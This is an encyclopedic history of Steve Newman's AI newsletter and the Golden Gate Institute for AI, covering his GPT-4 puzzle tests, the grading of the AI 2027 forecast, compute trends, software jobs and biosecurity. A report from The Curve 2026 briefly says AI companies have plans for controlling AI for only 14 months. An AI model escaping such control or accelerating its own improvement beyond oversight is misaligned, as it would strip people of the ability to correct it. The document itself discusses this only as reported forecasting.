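# Steve Newman's newsletter from "Am I Stronger Yet?" to Second Thoughts: a history

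## The newsletter's origin and renaming in Newman's own accounts

Second Thoughts is a free Substack newsletter about progress in artificial intelligence (AI), written mainly by the software engineer Steve Newman. Newman began writing it in 2023 under the title "Am I Stronger Yet?" and renamed it in spring 2025, in the essay that announced a new nonprofit, the Golden Gate Institute for AI. He is best known as a co-founder of Writely, the startup that became Google Docs. He later founded Scalyr, a data-analysis company that the security firm SentinelOne bought in 2021.

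Much of the newsletter concerns large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Newman explained how they work in *Process vs. Product*, an Am I Stronger Yet? post from mid-2023. Such a model simply predicts the next word in a piece of text. Training starts with a network whose connection strengths are random, so it might complete "The capital of France is" with "toaster". The developers' software then adjusts the connections to make "Paris" more likely, and repeats this trillions of times with other text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

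### From Blogspot to Substack

The name "Am I Stronger Yet?" is older than the Substack. In *About This Blog*, the page that introduced the newsletter under that name, Newman mentions an "older and less interesting incarnation" on Blogspot, Google's free blogging service, with posts from 2010 through 2012. He founded Scalyr in 2011 and, by his own account, quickly became too busy for personal blogging, and the blog lapsed for about a decade. In early 2023 he left the company that had acquired Scalyr, and by April he was posting on Substack.

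Newman explained the name "Am I Stronger Yet?" as a joke about his programming bugs, though it sounds like a question about AI. He had been producing bugs since he learned to program in 1975, and if "that which does not kill me makes me stronger", nearly fifty years of them should have made him much stronger. The joke also fit his plan for the newsletter, which was to offer thoughts on "a variety of technical topics" from someone who had made nearly every possible mistake. He would write about AI "to begin with".

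In *Steve Newman*, a fellow's profile on the Roots of Progress Institute's site, Newman says he "fell down the AI rabbit hole" on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time. That day, 14 March 2023, fits well with the restart of the blog, but an early post suggests that his interest began sooner. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them*, published in early April 2023 and now in the Second Thoughts archive, he listed among his qualifications "a few months" of reading papers and blogs and listening to podcasts. He would therefore have started in the winter, when ChatGPT was new and GPT-4 had not come out. Probably he was already following the subject and GPT-4 turned an interest into an occupation. He made the 2023 remark much closer to the events than the profile, which seems to simplify them in hindsight.

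That April post seems to be the first on the Substack. Newman introduces it as the start of a series on how capable AI systems are, where they are headed, how worried or excited people should be, and what anyone can do about it. The old About page states this purpose in the same words. The post is about GPT-4's limits. Newman gave the model small puzzles and concluded that it relied heavily on patterns memorised from its training text and could not plan ahead. He judged it far from human-level intelligence, though useful for a good deal of real work.

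Newman acknowledged that his only experience with AI was the enemy control logic for Spectre, a tank battle game he wrote in the early 1990s, and one course at Stanford. He hoped to bring a "thoughtful outsider's perspective", backed by a lifetime of watching other technologies "stumble their way into the world". He thought most writing on AI dealt with either tricks for getting better marketing copy out of ChatGPT or the theoretical limits of superintelligence, so he planned to write about the period in between, which he considered the hardest to predict.

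In the post, Newman complained of "confusing and conflicting discussion" about how intelligent GPT-4 was. He responded in 2023 by working out his own view and publishing it. Two years later, the same complaint became his reason for starting an institute.

### The announcement of spring 2025

Newman explained the change of title in *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, in Second Thoughts. His text gives no date, but other evidence suggests that it appeared between about the end of April and mid-May 2025. He mentions a podcast interview that had "just dropped", and that interview came out on 17 April. *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…*, a guest post by Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman (2025), ran under a note from Newman promising news of their joint project "very soon", so the announcement came later. The guest post describes a study by the AI evaluation group METR as six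 weeks old. METR published the study on 19 March, which dates the guest post to about the end of April. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025), an entry in a directory of civic technology projects, dates from 15 May. Mid-May is a less certain limit than the end of April, because the directory's editors could have come across the institute before Newman wrote about it.

The essay opens with Newman recalling that he once heard Jeff Bezos describe an entrepreneur as someone who is never satisfied, and recognised himself. He and his Writely co-founders had been fed up with emailing Word files back and forth, and he now felt the same way about the state of discussion about AI. His main example was a pair of forecasts.

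The first was AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others had published that April, in which superintelligence arrives in as little as three years. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and had written what Newman calls a prescient forecast in 2021. Lifland had a strong record in forecasting competitions. The second was the podcast interview "AGI is Still 30 Years Away", in which Dwarkesh Patel talked to two researchers from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Newman rated both among the best sources available, but he could not reconcile them, even with 40 years in technology and a large part of every day spent following AI. "Is transformative AI 3 years away, or 30?" he asked, and said that readers had to decide whom to believe.

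The forecasts are further apart than "3 or 30" suggests because they concern different milestones. AI 2027 predicts superintelligence decades before the Epoch researchers expect AGI, which is easier to reach. Newman names both milestones correctly but doesn't explain how the difference widens the gap, which would have helped his case.

Newman then moves from frustration to fear. He argues that AI is developing too quickly for experts to reach a consensus, and that the stakes are too high to wait for one. AI could transform health care and give every child a tutor, if unnecessary restrictions do not cripple it. It could also upset labour markets, help bioterrorists and enable new kinds of surveillance, unless people find ways to prevent this. Policymakers and company leaders have to make decisions anyway, and they can't navigate them while the experts are "talking past one another".

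Most of the essay is carefully balanced between enthusiasm and worry, but Newman takes a side when he gives the failure to adopt "basic transparency measures" as an example of a bad decision caused by confusion. Some opponents of those measures would say they understood the proposals and disliked them, but Newman doesn't really consider that possibility. He treats conflict over AI largely as a failure of communication, and his remedies follow from this view.

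### Conversations and explanations

The institute would bring together experts who rarely meet and publish analysis that a broad audience could follow. Newman expected participants to supply the newsletter with ideas and corrections, and the newsletter to carry the results to people who had not been in the room. The guest post on software jobs had already come about this way. At a dinner on the nature of knowledge work, someone remarked that the jobs AI companies know best are those of their own staff. Newman and Stinebrickner-Kauffman then interviewed more than 25 people in and around the technology industry.

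Newman's profile at the Roots of Progress Institute appears to describe an earlier form of the same plan, an unnamed "nonprofit initiative" that would pair productive discussions about AI with accessible explainers drawn from them. The missing name suggests that he wrote the profile before the announcement. If so, the plan for the nonprofit came first and the newsletter's new title followed from it.

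Newman's evidence that conversation would help was The Curve, a conference in Berkeley in November 2024. Rachel Weinberg founded and ran it before the institute existed. Newman recalls "several hundred people" from AI companies, Washington think tanks, startups, safety organisations and universities. *The Curve 2025* (2025), a Second Thoughts post inviting applications for the next conference, gives the figure as 220 and describes the institute as "partly inspired" by the event. OODA Loop's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* preserves an independent description by a journalist who attended. The questions on the programme included whether AI threatens human existence, when governments should regulate it, and when to expect AGI. Newman would soon complain of being unable to follow much the same disputes.

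Newman calls the conference a "smash success" and quotes satisfied guests. Kevin Roose of The New York Times felt that history was happening there. Dave Kasten, a policy consultant, left with a more detailed understanding of the views of people as far apart as Kokotajlo and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Praise selected by a host is weak evidence, and most of it is about how good the conversations were. Newman makes the stronger claim that putting the right people together reduces confusion. Kasten's remark bears on that claim a little, as does a list Newman links to of what another participant, Nathan Young, had changed his mind about. Nothing in the essay shows that a policy or a published forecast changed as a result.

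The conference became a regular event, as Newman had said it would. The institute planned a second edition for 250 people in October 2025, co-hosted by Manifund, a charitable funding platform, but 350 attended, according to *Reflections on The Curve* in Second Thoughts. The participants were still a varied group. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and Joe Allen of War Room, Steve Bannon's political show.

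Weinberg co-founded the institute with Newman and became its director of events. Stinebrickner-Kauffman, the third founder, became chief executive. She had run a social impact venture fund and built a consulting practice that advised nonprofits on AI. Newman became chairman and president. The institute has received philanthropic funding, including a $450,000 core support grant from the Packard Foundation.

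### The new title and its promises

The title "Second Thoughts" refers to the newsletter's timing. When something happens in AI, Newman wrote, "we won't be the first to write about it". After others published their reactions, the newsletter would compare them, look for common threads and identify the questions underneath the disagreements. On his About page for the new title, Newman writes that announcements, research papers, policy proposals and quick takes "are all first thoughts", and that there are too many to keep up with. The phrase also suggests a change of mind, which would suit a writer who admires people for revising their views, though Newman doesn't mention that meaning.

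He announced four topics:

- how rapidly AI capabilities will advance
- how quickly the economy will adopt AI, with what effects, and how to spread the gains
- how democratic and other institutions must adapt
- how to bring about beneficial uses

The first of these covers most of what he set out to explore in 2023. The other three move toward economics and government, where a software career is less useful and outside experts matter more. No heading mentions safety or misuse, although the essay earlier lists bioterrorism and surveillance among the dangers. Newman's old question, "how worried or excited should we be", also has no heading of its own.

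Newman said in the essay that the newsletter would publish more and better posts, and that Stinebrickner-Kauffman and Weinberg would also write for it. He also said that a post was in preparation on four rival accounts of the future, which were AI 2027, the Epoch interview, *Situational Awareness* and *AI as Normal Technology*. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread and change society gradually, as earlier major technologies did. Comparing these accounts would put the newsletter's new title into practice and answer the essay's opening complaint.

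An announcement like this is good evidence of what Newman intended and how he wanted readers to see the newsletter. But he was also asking for subscribers and introducing a new organisation, so he had an incentive to make ambitious promises about future output. Only the posts and the publication record can show whether he and his partners kept those promises.

### Two About pages

The same caution applies to the descriptions Newman wrote for each title. Comparing them is still useful, because in each he had to state the newsletter's purpose briefly. The newsletter directory Sidestack still lists the old tagline.

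| | Am I Stronger Yet? | Second Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Tagline | "Thoughts on AI and distributed systems after 40+ years in tech" | "Accessible analysis of the big issues in AI" |
| Declared subject | Technical topics in general, with AI first | AI |
| Main material | Newman's own experience and reasoning | Other people's analyses, compared and summarised |
| Who speaks | Newman | Newman, with partners at the institute |

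Newman's own field was distributed systems, meaning software that runs across many computers at once. At Google he had been technical lead on the company's first transactional database to span several regions. The second tagline omits both distributed systems and the 40 years. Newman asked readers of the old page to trust him because of his experience, while on the new one he offers to read what they have no time for and "help you make sense of the tumult". The new page still includes his career, but further down.

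The newsletter probably narrowed to AI less than these pages suggest. Newman planned to cover "a variety of technical topics" when the blog had barely started, and both the old About page and the first post put AI at the front. His method changed more. In 2023 he proposed to think a subject through in public as an outsider. By 2025 he was writing that "the people doing the work" were best placed to explain AI, and that his job was to get them talking and reconcile what they said.

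Another description, beside the old tagline at Sidestack, falls somewhere between the two. In it, Newman says he is working to "help steer the trajectory of AI development toward positive outcomes for society". Neither About page states this ambition to influence events so openly, but it fits the institute, whose founders wanted to reach people with decisions to make.

The newsletter's intended audience is less clear. Newman's About page describes it as "a broad audience", while his Roots of Progress profile puts policymakers first. The Golden Gate Institute for AI calls Second Thoughts "our publication" and describes its purpose as helping leaders make sense of AI. A post that explains everything a general reader needs may be slow going for an official who follows the subject daily.

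## What the posts show: from explaining language models to weighing forecasts

In 2023 much of Newman's evidence about AI came from his own tests. For his April post on GPT-4, now in the Second Thoughts archive, he typed puzzles into ChatGPT and published the transcripts. By 2026 he was comparing other people's forecasts, and the forecasters were posting corrections in the comments.

### Puzzles for GPT-4

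OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 earned the top score on nine Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit, and passed calculus. Newman wanted to know why the same model failed at easy problems. He asked it to pick three numbers that would form a prime when written side by side. It picked 2, 3 and 7 and stated that 237 was prime, though 237 is 3 × 79. When he asked whether this was correct, it replied that it was not and offered 231, which is also a multiple of 3.

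His best test used an old riddle. A traveller has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time, and can't leave the goat alone with either of the others. The solution starts with the goat, and GPT-4 found it. Newman then changed the rules so that the traveller couldn't leave the cabbage with either of the others, and so had to take it first. GPT-4 still took the goat first, through a long series of corrections, and when he finally ruled the goat out, it took the wolf. In a fresh chat he replaced the three items with the made-up words "bleem", "fleem" and "gleem", and the model answered perfectly. The puzzle has the same structure in every version, so the familiar words probably misled the model.

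Newman took such results as support for his view that GPT-4 mostly "already knows" its answers rather than working them out. He thought people were partly similar, since they also rely on patterns they have learned. But a person stuck on the altered riddle would eventually notice they were confused, while GPT-4 kept going.

Another test suggested a way around the limit. Newman asked GPT-4 to add up the number of letters in "Afghanistan", the number of signs of the zodiac and the number of people who have walked on the Moon. GPT-4 wrote out its steps and got 35, the correct answer. When he allowed it to reply with only a single number, it gave 55, then 43 and 63 on further tries. A model of this kind does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so writing more words lets it do more computation on the problem.

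Newman said he usually needed one to three tries to get a good example, and that between tries he changed the question rather than asking for new answers until one suited him. The chats are good evidence that GPT-4 could fail in these ways, but because he was looking for failures, we can't use them to estimate how often it did.

### Finished text and unfinished work

About three months later, in the Am I Stronger Yet? post *Process vs. Product*, Newman tried to explain the weakness. Developers train a language model on finished text. It gets the Sherlock Holmes stories but not how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots, and working code but not the debugging. A model can learn the capital of France this way. Long multiplication is harder, and schools teach it as a procedure instead of giving pupils solved sums and leaving them to find the pattern. GPT-4 tried ten times to multiply 3,523 by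 5,573 and got it wrong every time.

He added that the training gives every word equal weight. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", then by Newman's account "The capital city of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" are equally good guesses, because each differs from the original by one word. Much of the training therefore goes into matching style, and comparatively little into getting things right.

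Someone writing a textbook keeps stopping to revise the outline, look something up or fix an earlier example. Newman argued that developers would have to train models on steps like these, but nobody has a trillion recorded steps of novel-writing. Developers could record people at work, as Google had done with its programmers' edits, or let the model practise by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo had become a superhuman Go player this way, but a novel, unlike a game of Go, has no winner. Newman also dismissed the popular shortcut of having a language model split a large job into steps and handle each one separately, because he thought people discover many of the steps in a hard task only as they work. He called language models "a side track" on the path to human-level intelligence.

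A reader who had followed computer chess since the early 1980s objected in the comments. The reader wrote that experts had attributed the programs' success at each stage to mere calculation and kept saying that computers would never have new ideas. Then faster machines found attacks and defences that strong players had ruled out. The reader suggested that scale alone might do the same for language models.

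Newman replied that AI would eventually surpass people at pretty much everything, but not through scale alone. As he understood it, the chess computer Deep Blue ran an older design on bigger hardware, while Go had needed new algorithms. A future model might prove something like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but he would be shocked if the proof didn't take at least hours, and he thought it could plausibly take months or years. The model would therefore need a way to organise its work, which he didn't expect from a system that only adds words to the end of a text. He admitted that he might end up in the same position as the chess experts.

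Since Newman wrote the two posts, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. His diagnosis has held up better than his predictions. Developers added the kind of practice he thought was missing, but the shortcut he dismissed also became standard. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), he describes coding agents such as Claude Code as tools that break large projects into tasks a model can handle, and says he pays $200 a month to use them.

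### When the focus moved

Newman's 2023 posts were already motivated by a question about the future. He opens *Process vs. Product* by asking how long it will take AI to reach human-level general intelligence, and he planned to finish the series with a timeline. He quoted experts, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who expected that AGI would need a handful of further innovations, but he used the quotes to support his own case. He did not yet set out two opposing views and ask what would decide between them.

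That change started before the new title. The interviews for the guest post on software jobs came before the renaming essay, so Newman was collecting other people's views for at least some weeks while the newsletter was still called "Am I Stronger Yet?". An earlier start is plausible, because The Curve, the conference he uses as a model for productive disagreement, dates from November 2024. But what he heard there doesn't show what he was publishing at the time.

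A few posts can show how Newman worked at particular dates, but not how often he worked that way or when he began. A single post from 2024 that weighed rival forecasts, for example, would move the start back by months. Comparing two explainers from 2023 with a forecasting dispute from 2026 also tends to exaggerate the contrast. A proper test would sort every post in the archive by subject and method and count them by year.

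Newman's remarks elsewhere fit the change. In 2023 he offered readers the perspective of one thoughtful outsider. Eli Pariser (2026) reports in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that Newman opened that October's conference by telling the audience that no one person could make sense of developments any longer, but that fortunately there was more than one person in the room.

### "Is AI 2027 Coming True?"

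Newman's spring 2026 post of this name is a good example of his later method. He sorts opinion into an "explosive" camp and an "it's-complicated" camp, and asks which camp events are supporting. He also partly keeps a promise he made a year earlier to compare four rival accounts, since the post deals with at least two of them, AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology.

AI 2027 belongs to the explosive camp. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. Its models take over coding, then help build better models, and superintelligence arrives in 2027. The key quantity is AI R&D uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research and development. An uplift of 2 means the work goes twice as fast.

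Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so a normal technology can still matter a lot. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Newman reduces this side to a few claims: AI's success on benchmarks and in coding won't carry over easily to messier work; adoption will be delayed and limited even where AI is useful; and AI won't become radically superhuman, because the real world is often too complex for genius to replace trial and error.

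One reader thought this set the bar too low, since all of it could be true without AI being a normal technology. The complaint seems fair. Most of these claims just imply a slower pace for AI, and only the one about superhuman ability rules out the ending of AI 2027.

Newman's most useful point is that the camps predict much the same things until "strong AGI" arrives. If so, progress that matches the early chapters of AI 2027 is little evidence that the last ones will come true. Another reader described the scenario as two stories. In the first, which can come true without the second, things carry on fairly normally until early 2027. In the second, AI suddenly takes over most office work.

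Newman originally wrote that the two views "do not diverge" before strong AGI. Lifland replied that, taken literally, this would leave no evidence for choosing between them, although Newman spent much of the post looking for some. Newman agreed that he had overstated it and changed the phrase to "do not diverge much". The correction matters because uplift is one area where the two views should diverge early, since the explosive view depends on AI substantially speeding up AI research.

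Newman is almost certain that a singularity, a point past which AI changes the world beyond recognition, will come within a few decades. When this surprised a reader, he referred them to his December 2025 post on an "unrecognizable age", where he had sketched his reasons. He had told the chess reader something similar in 2023. So his doubts about AI 2027 mainly concern its speed and mechanism.

### The forecasters' grades

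In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in February against events up to the end of 2025. The quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace on average. Scores on a standard coding benchmark had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories to get the 65%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. A plain average of the predictions is 75%.

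Newman thought even 65% was generous. He wrote that the figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres, while uplift, which he considered the most important part of the forecast, was at only 17% of what the forecasters had predicted. He noted in their favour that revenue was at 80%.

Lifland explained in the comments that the 80% was an average of two predictions, one for revenue and one for company valuations. Revenue was ahead of the scenario and valuations had been at 44%, though both had risen since the grading. Kokotajlo added that revenue is closely related to what AI can do in the real world, so Newman shouldn't treat it as a side note. He also pointed out that a remark Newman had quoted, about AI propaganda being less effective than feared, was about his 2021 forecast, not AI 2027.

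The 17% is harder to interpret, and the comments don't clarify it. The grading uses a multiplier, where 1x means progress is on schedule and 0.5x means it is half as fast. For example, in AI 2027 the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, within three months of publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, which gives a multiplier a little under 0.5x. By the same method, a score of 17% for uplift would mean that after nine or ten months AI was speeding up research about as much as the scenario had expected after less than two.

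Newman had described 17% as a share of the predicted level of uplift, which is a different claim. Lifland corrected him but introduced another confusion by writing that progress was "17% slower" than predicted. That would mean a score of 83%, which is higher than the scenario's overall grade and doesn't fit his remark in the same comment that the number was "so low".

The score is low because Lifland and Kokotajlo had come to think that they overestimated uplift at the starting point. In a trial by METR, open-source developers had taken longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools. The forecasters lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for its beginning. Kokotajlo said that uplift was growing at roughly the rate they expected, but from a lower level. This is mixed news for both camps,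 because a lower start delays the explosion but growth at the expected rate leaves the mechanism behind it intact.

Newman and Lifland also disagreed about how to interpret AI revenue. Newman had written that businesses can find it difficult to integrate AI into their work. Lifland thought this was weak evidence compared with the growth in sales. Newman answered that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, on the order of $60 billion a year, was crazily high for such a young technology but crazily low for AI as capable as the benchmarks implied. Nobody had calculated how much revenue AI with those benchmark scores should earn, so this was more of an impression than a measurement, but it does explain how both sides could feel encouraged by the same sales figures.

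Newman inserted two marked corrections in the post and said he would add notes on two points that Lifland had raised, including how fast AI would improve once it had fully automated its own research. He regretted not having contacted the forecasters before publishing, and explained that he had built the piece around AI 2027 only very late in the writing. The oversight was awkward because he was a founder of an institute meant to get such people talking. Still, the exchange served that purpose, since two experts and their critic cleared up several misunderstandings in public and the post improved.

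The forecasters had already begun shortening their timelines. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The term means AI so good at coding that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead later re-graded the scenario and put the overall pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of what it had predicted. Uplift was still well behind the scenario, partly because of the revised starting point, but it was growing quickly. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated speedup in coding rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Kokotajlo's own estimate was 2x, since employees probably exaggerate, and the speedup for AI research as a whole is smaller than for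 coding.

### Compute and the companies

Newman continued to make his own judgements. He thanked ten people for their suggestions on *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, published on 19 May 2026, but he stated most of its conclusions in his own voice, drawing partly on his memories of the early web.

Newman explains the speed of AI progress by comparing it with the web's. The web spread rapidly in the 1990s because computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place. AI had a similar "overhang" of unused potential when ChatGPT appeared. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could adapt them to AI. Huge amounts of text were already in digital form, and most office work had moved onto computers, where AI could reach it. He writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022 and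 is doubling every seven months. Doubling at that rate over the whole period would give less than a 200-fold increase, so if both figures are right, growth was faster earlier.

The other force he describes is success. OpenAI and Anthropic attract investment, customers and talented staff because they lead, which helps them stay ahead. Newman distinguishes this from recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, though he thinks that is also starting in 2026. A reader disputed that it had started, saying that OpenAI reported effectively no recursive self-improvement in its safety document for GPT-5.5.

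Newman expected the overhang to run down over the next few years. AI agents can work for hours on a single request, and demand for computing power was already outrunning supply. Rental prices for four-year-old chips, which had been falling, were soaring. He concluded that the brief period when almost anyone could use the best AI for $20 a month was ending, and that people and companies who couldn't afford the newest agents might struggle to compete. He thought progress might slow as a result, but he didn't expect it to stop.

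Newman thought OpenAI and Anthropic were too close to call. He said Anthropic had led in coding agents over the winter, but OpenAI was catching up while Anthropic suffered frequent outages. He called Google "the most surprising failure" because it had invented the key technologies but couldn't keep pace with the leaders. His evidence included an informal survey in which fewer than one per cent of respondents preferred Gemini for coding, though he acknowledged that the audience might lean toward Anthropic. He still thought it unwise to count Google out, given its money, chips and data.

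He wrote that Chinese developers were about eight months behind, more than the usual estimate of three to six, because their models do better on benchmarks than in real use. He attributed much of the gap to American export controls on chips. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives about four months on a combined benchmark measure, but also suggests that this understates the real gap. By December 2026 Google had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead with Gemini 4, and the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

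## The publication record: authors, form, frequency and readers

Newman writes most of Second Thoughts, but other people have written at least six posts since spring 2025. Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman wrote one, Eli Pariser two and Abi Olvera three. There may well be more. The metadata for Pariser's October 2026 guest post lists Newman as the author, so a program can't reliably count guest posts. Anyone counting them has to open each post and read the note at the top.

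### Interviews about software jobs

Stinebrickner-Kauffman's post of spring 2025 is the earliest known guest post. After she and Newman hosted their dinner on knowledge work, they wondered whether AI companies would automate their own employees' jobs first. She saw four reasons the companies might: their engineers understand the work, it is fairly easy to check whether code runs correctly, there is a huge amount of public code to train models on, and the companies badly want to speed up their own research.

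The strong consensus among the 25 or so engineers, managers and others they interviewed was that layoffs came mainly from interest rates and a correction after the pandemic, rather than from AI. AI saved a lot of time on small, new, well-defined projects, or when an engineer was learning a new programming language. On other work the gains were modest, and the time people spent checking and fixing the output could cancel them. The biggest gains went to people who weren't engineers by job title but knew enough about code to ask for what they wanted. One man who had left engineering about a decade earlier was routinely building websites and tools he would otherwise never have written.

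Many interviewees said their companies had practically stopped hiring junior engineers and data analysts, and some of the bootcamps that train new programmers were closing. A manager at a company of about 200 people didn't think AI was making his team more productive yet, but his bosses expected AI to do entry-level work within a year, and this had changed who they wanted to hire. Experienced engineers had meanwhile become more valuable, because they could quickly see what was wrong with a large piece of AI-written code.

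A bootcamp told her that the job market was just as weak in industries such as finance, where employers ban staff from using AI tools. She takes this as a sign that AI isn't the main cause of the weak market. But bootcamps mostly train beginners, so the observation also counts against her claim that AI is probably a major factor in the fall in entry-level hiring. Banks may have been expecting to lift their bans, which would reconcile the observation with her claim, but she doesn't argue this.

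Most of the interviewees worked at technology companies, although most engineers work in other industries. Stinebrickner-Kauffman points this out and assumes that what happens at technology companies will later happen elsewhere. She doesn't explain how she and Newman chose the people. The interviews are good evidence of how AI was affecting decisions at particular companies, but they can't show how common those decisions were.

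She had heard three theories about the future of the profession:

- **More engineers.** Economists call it the Jevons paradox when a thing becomes cheaper and people buy so much more of it that total spending rises. Cheap code could increase demand for software so much that companies need more engineers.
- **More of the same.** An experienced engineer told her that every 10 or 20 years a new layer of tools automates work that used to take expertise. The profession adapts each time, and AI is the next layer. Stinebrickner-Kauffman named this theory after the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which everything has happened before.
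- **Full automation.** AI replaces a large share of jobs, and engineering is among the first to go.

She thought all three were possible and leaned toward the third, expecting a steep decline in engineering jobs even if AI didn't cause mass unemployment. If the profession survived, she expected companies that hire no juniors to eventually run out of seniors, and none of her interviewees knew how to prevent that.

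### The 90% forecast

That spring Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that AI could be writing 90% of all code by the end of 2025. Stinebrickner-Kauffman didn't believe it, because AI tools were poor at managing complexity and had no lasting memory, and her interviews suggested that even technology companies change their habits slowly. She allowed that it might happen at "a few weird organizations", but thought that counting them would be against the spirit of the forecast.

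In October 2025 a senior official at an AI company said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at one of the leading developers. Pariser reported the remark in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, along with another participant's objection that AI companies know their own work unusually well and so underestimate how hard it will be to use AI this heavily elsewhere. A guest at the original dinner had made much the same point. A year later Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed the figure in a securities filing.

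Amodei was therefore roughly right about companies like his own. Stinebrickner-Kauffman's doubt was about all code, and nothing suggests that AI was writing 90% of it by the end of 2025. But the organisations she treated as exceptions included those building AI, where faster coding matters most for the technology's future.

She also relied on METR's study, which she read as suggesting that AI would need five to ten years to reliably do messy engineering tasks that take a skilled person a month. She added that newer models might be ahead of the trend, and they were. In November 2026, METR reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, it would pass a working month (about 170 hours) in autumn 2027, less than three years after her post. Doing messy work reliably is harder than succeeding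 half the time on tasks with checkable answers, so she could still be right, but ten years now looks much too long.

### Two reports from The Curve

Pariser wrote *The Filter Bubble*, a book about personalised media, and co-directs New_ Public, a nonprofit that works on online communities. He doesn't work for the institute. Newman published notes on The Curve in both 2025 and 2026, and together they give a rough record of how opinion there changed.

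In 2025 Pariser found a general sense that recursive self-improvement was still some time away, "possibly just a few years, possibly much longer". Sayash Kapoor and AI 2027's lead author shared a session on their points of agreement. Both thought that the size of coding tasks AI could complete alone might quadruple within a year, and that AI revenue might reach $60–70 billion a year in 2026. By the following spring Newman estimated the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about that level. Kapoor and the lead author disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thought was a long way off if it ever came.

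By October 2026 Pariser thought that most people he spoke to expected the cycle to begin in earnest within three to six months, unless something changed. A friend at a major AI company told him that the companies all had a plan for controlling AI for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan after that. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, expected a minimal form of superintelligence in perhaps five to ten years.

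Pariser saw only part of each conference and often couldn't name the speakers, so readers can't check much of what he reports. The guests also weren't a random sample of experts. Still, the change between the two years is large, and the same observer recorded it at the same event.

He also brought opinions that Newman would probably not have written. In the first report he argued that researchers should worry less about each AI model's values and more about how huge numbers of models will behave together, as one would with a society. He compared Anthropic, which warns about AI while building it, to someone who worries about climate change and so founds Shell to compete with Exxon.

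### Olvera on biological risk

Abi Olvera, a former diplomat and the institute's research director, began a four-part series in 2026 on whether AI makes biological weapons more likely. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on her interviews with biosecurity professionals who had decades of laboratory experience. They were less alarmed than the public debate would suggest, and Olvera thinks the difference is partly due to advocacy groups' incentive to dwell on the worst cases.

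Olvera argues that practical know-how remains a barrier. AI makes written information easier to find, but laboratory skill comes from years of supervised practice. In *Tacit Knowledge*, she concludes that most tests of AI models in this area may measure the wrong thing, because they examine textbook knowledge. She doesn't think the barrier is permanent, and even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected automation to weaken it eventually.

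A commenter with laboratory experience called Olvera's account "a slight exaggeration" and thought that much of the work needed less expertise than she implied. This is a reasonable concern, because people who have spent decades acquiring a skill may overestimate how hard it is to manage without it. But when two of the experts she consulted, Matt Sharkey and Michael Montague, gave very different estimates of how many people have the necessary resources, Olvera printed both with their reasoning.

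The series also changed the newsletter's emphasis. In the 2025 announcement, Newman had listed a wave of bioterrorism among the things AI might unleash. When he introduced *Tacit Knowledge*, he wrote that parts of the AI safety community may be overestimating the threat, at least in the near to medium term.

### The promised authors

In the announcement in Second Thoughts, Newman told readers to expect posts by Stinebrickner-Kauffman and Rachel Weinberg. Stinebrickner-Kauffman's only known post had already come out by then, and Weinberg has no known posts. Newman thanked both as collaborators in writing the announcement, which is the closest Weinberg is known to have come to writing for the newsletter.

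Lists of the newsletter's writers differ. Newman's About page lists him and Stinebrickner-Kauffman, while *Second Thoughts*, a June 2026 entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, lists Newman and Olvera. So Newman kept his promise to add authors, but most of them were people he hadn't named.

### From essays to planned series

Some of the newer formats predate the new title. The announcement already gave an example of a write-up from an expert discussion, a post on the many human activities AI wasn't yet much good at. Newman had also presented his first post, in April 2023, as the start of a series. By 2026 the newsletter was announcing the topics of later parts, so readers can check whether those parts appeared.

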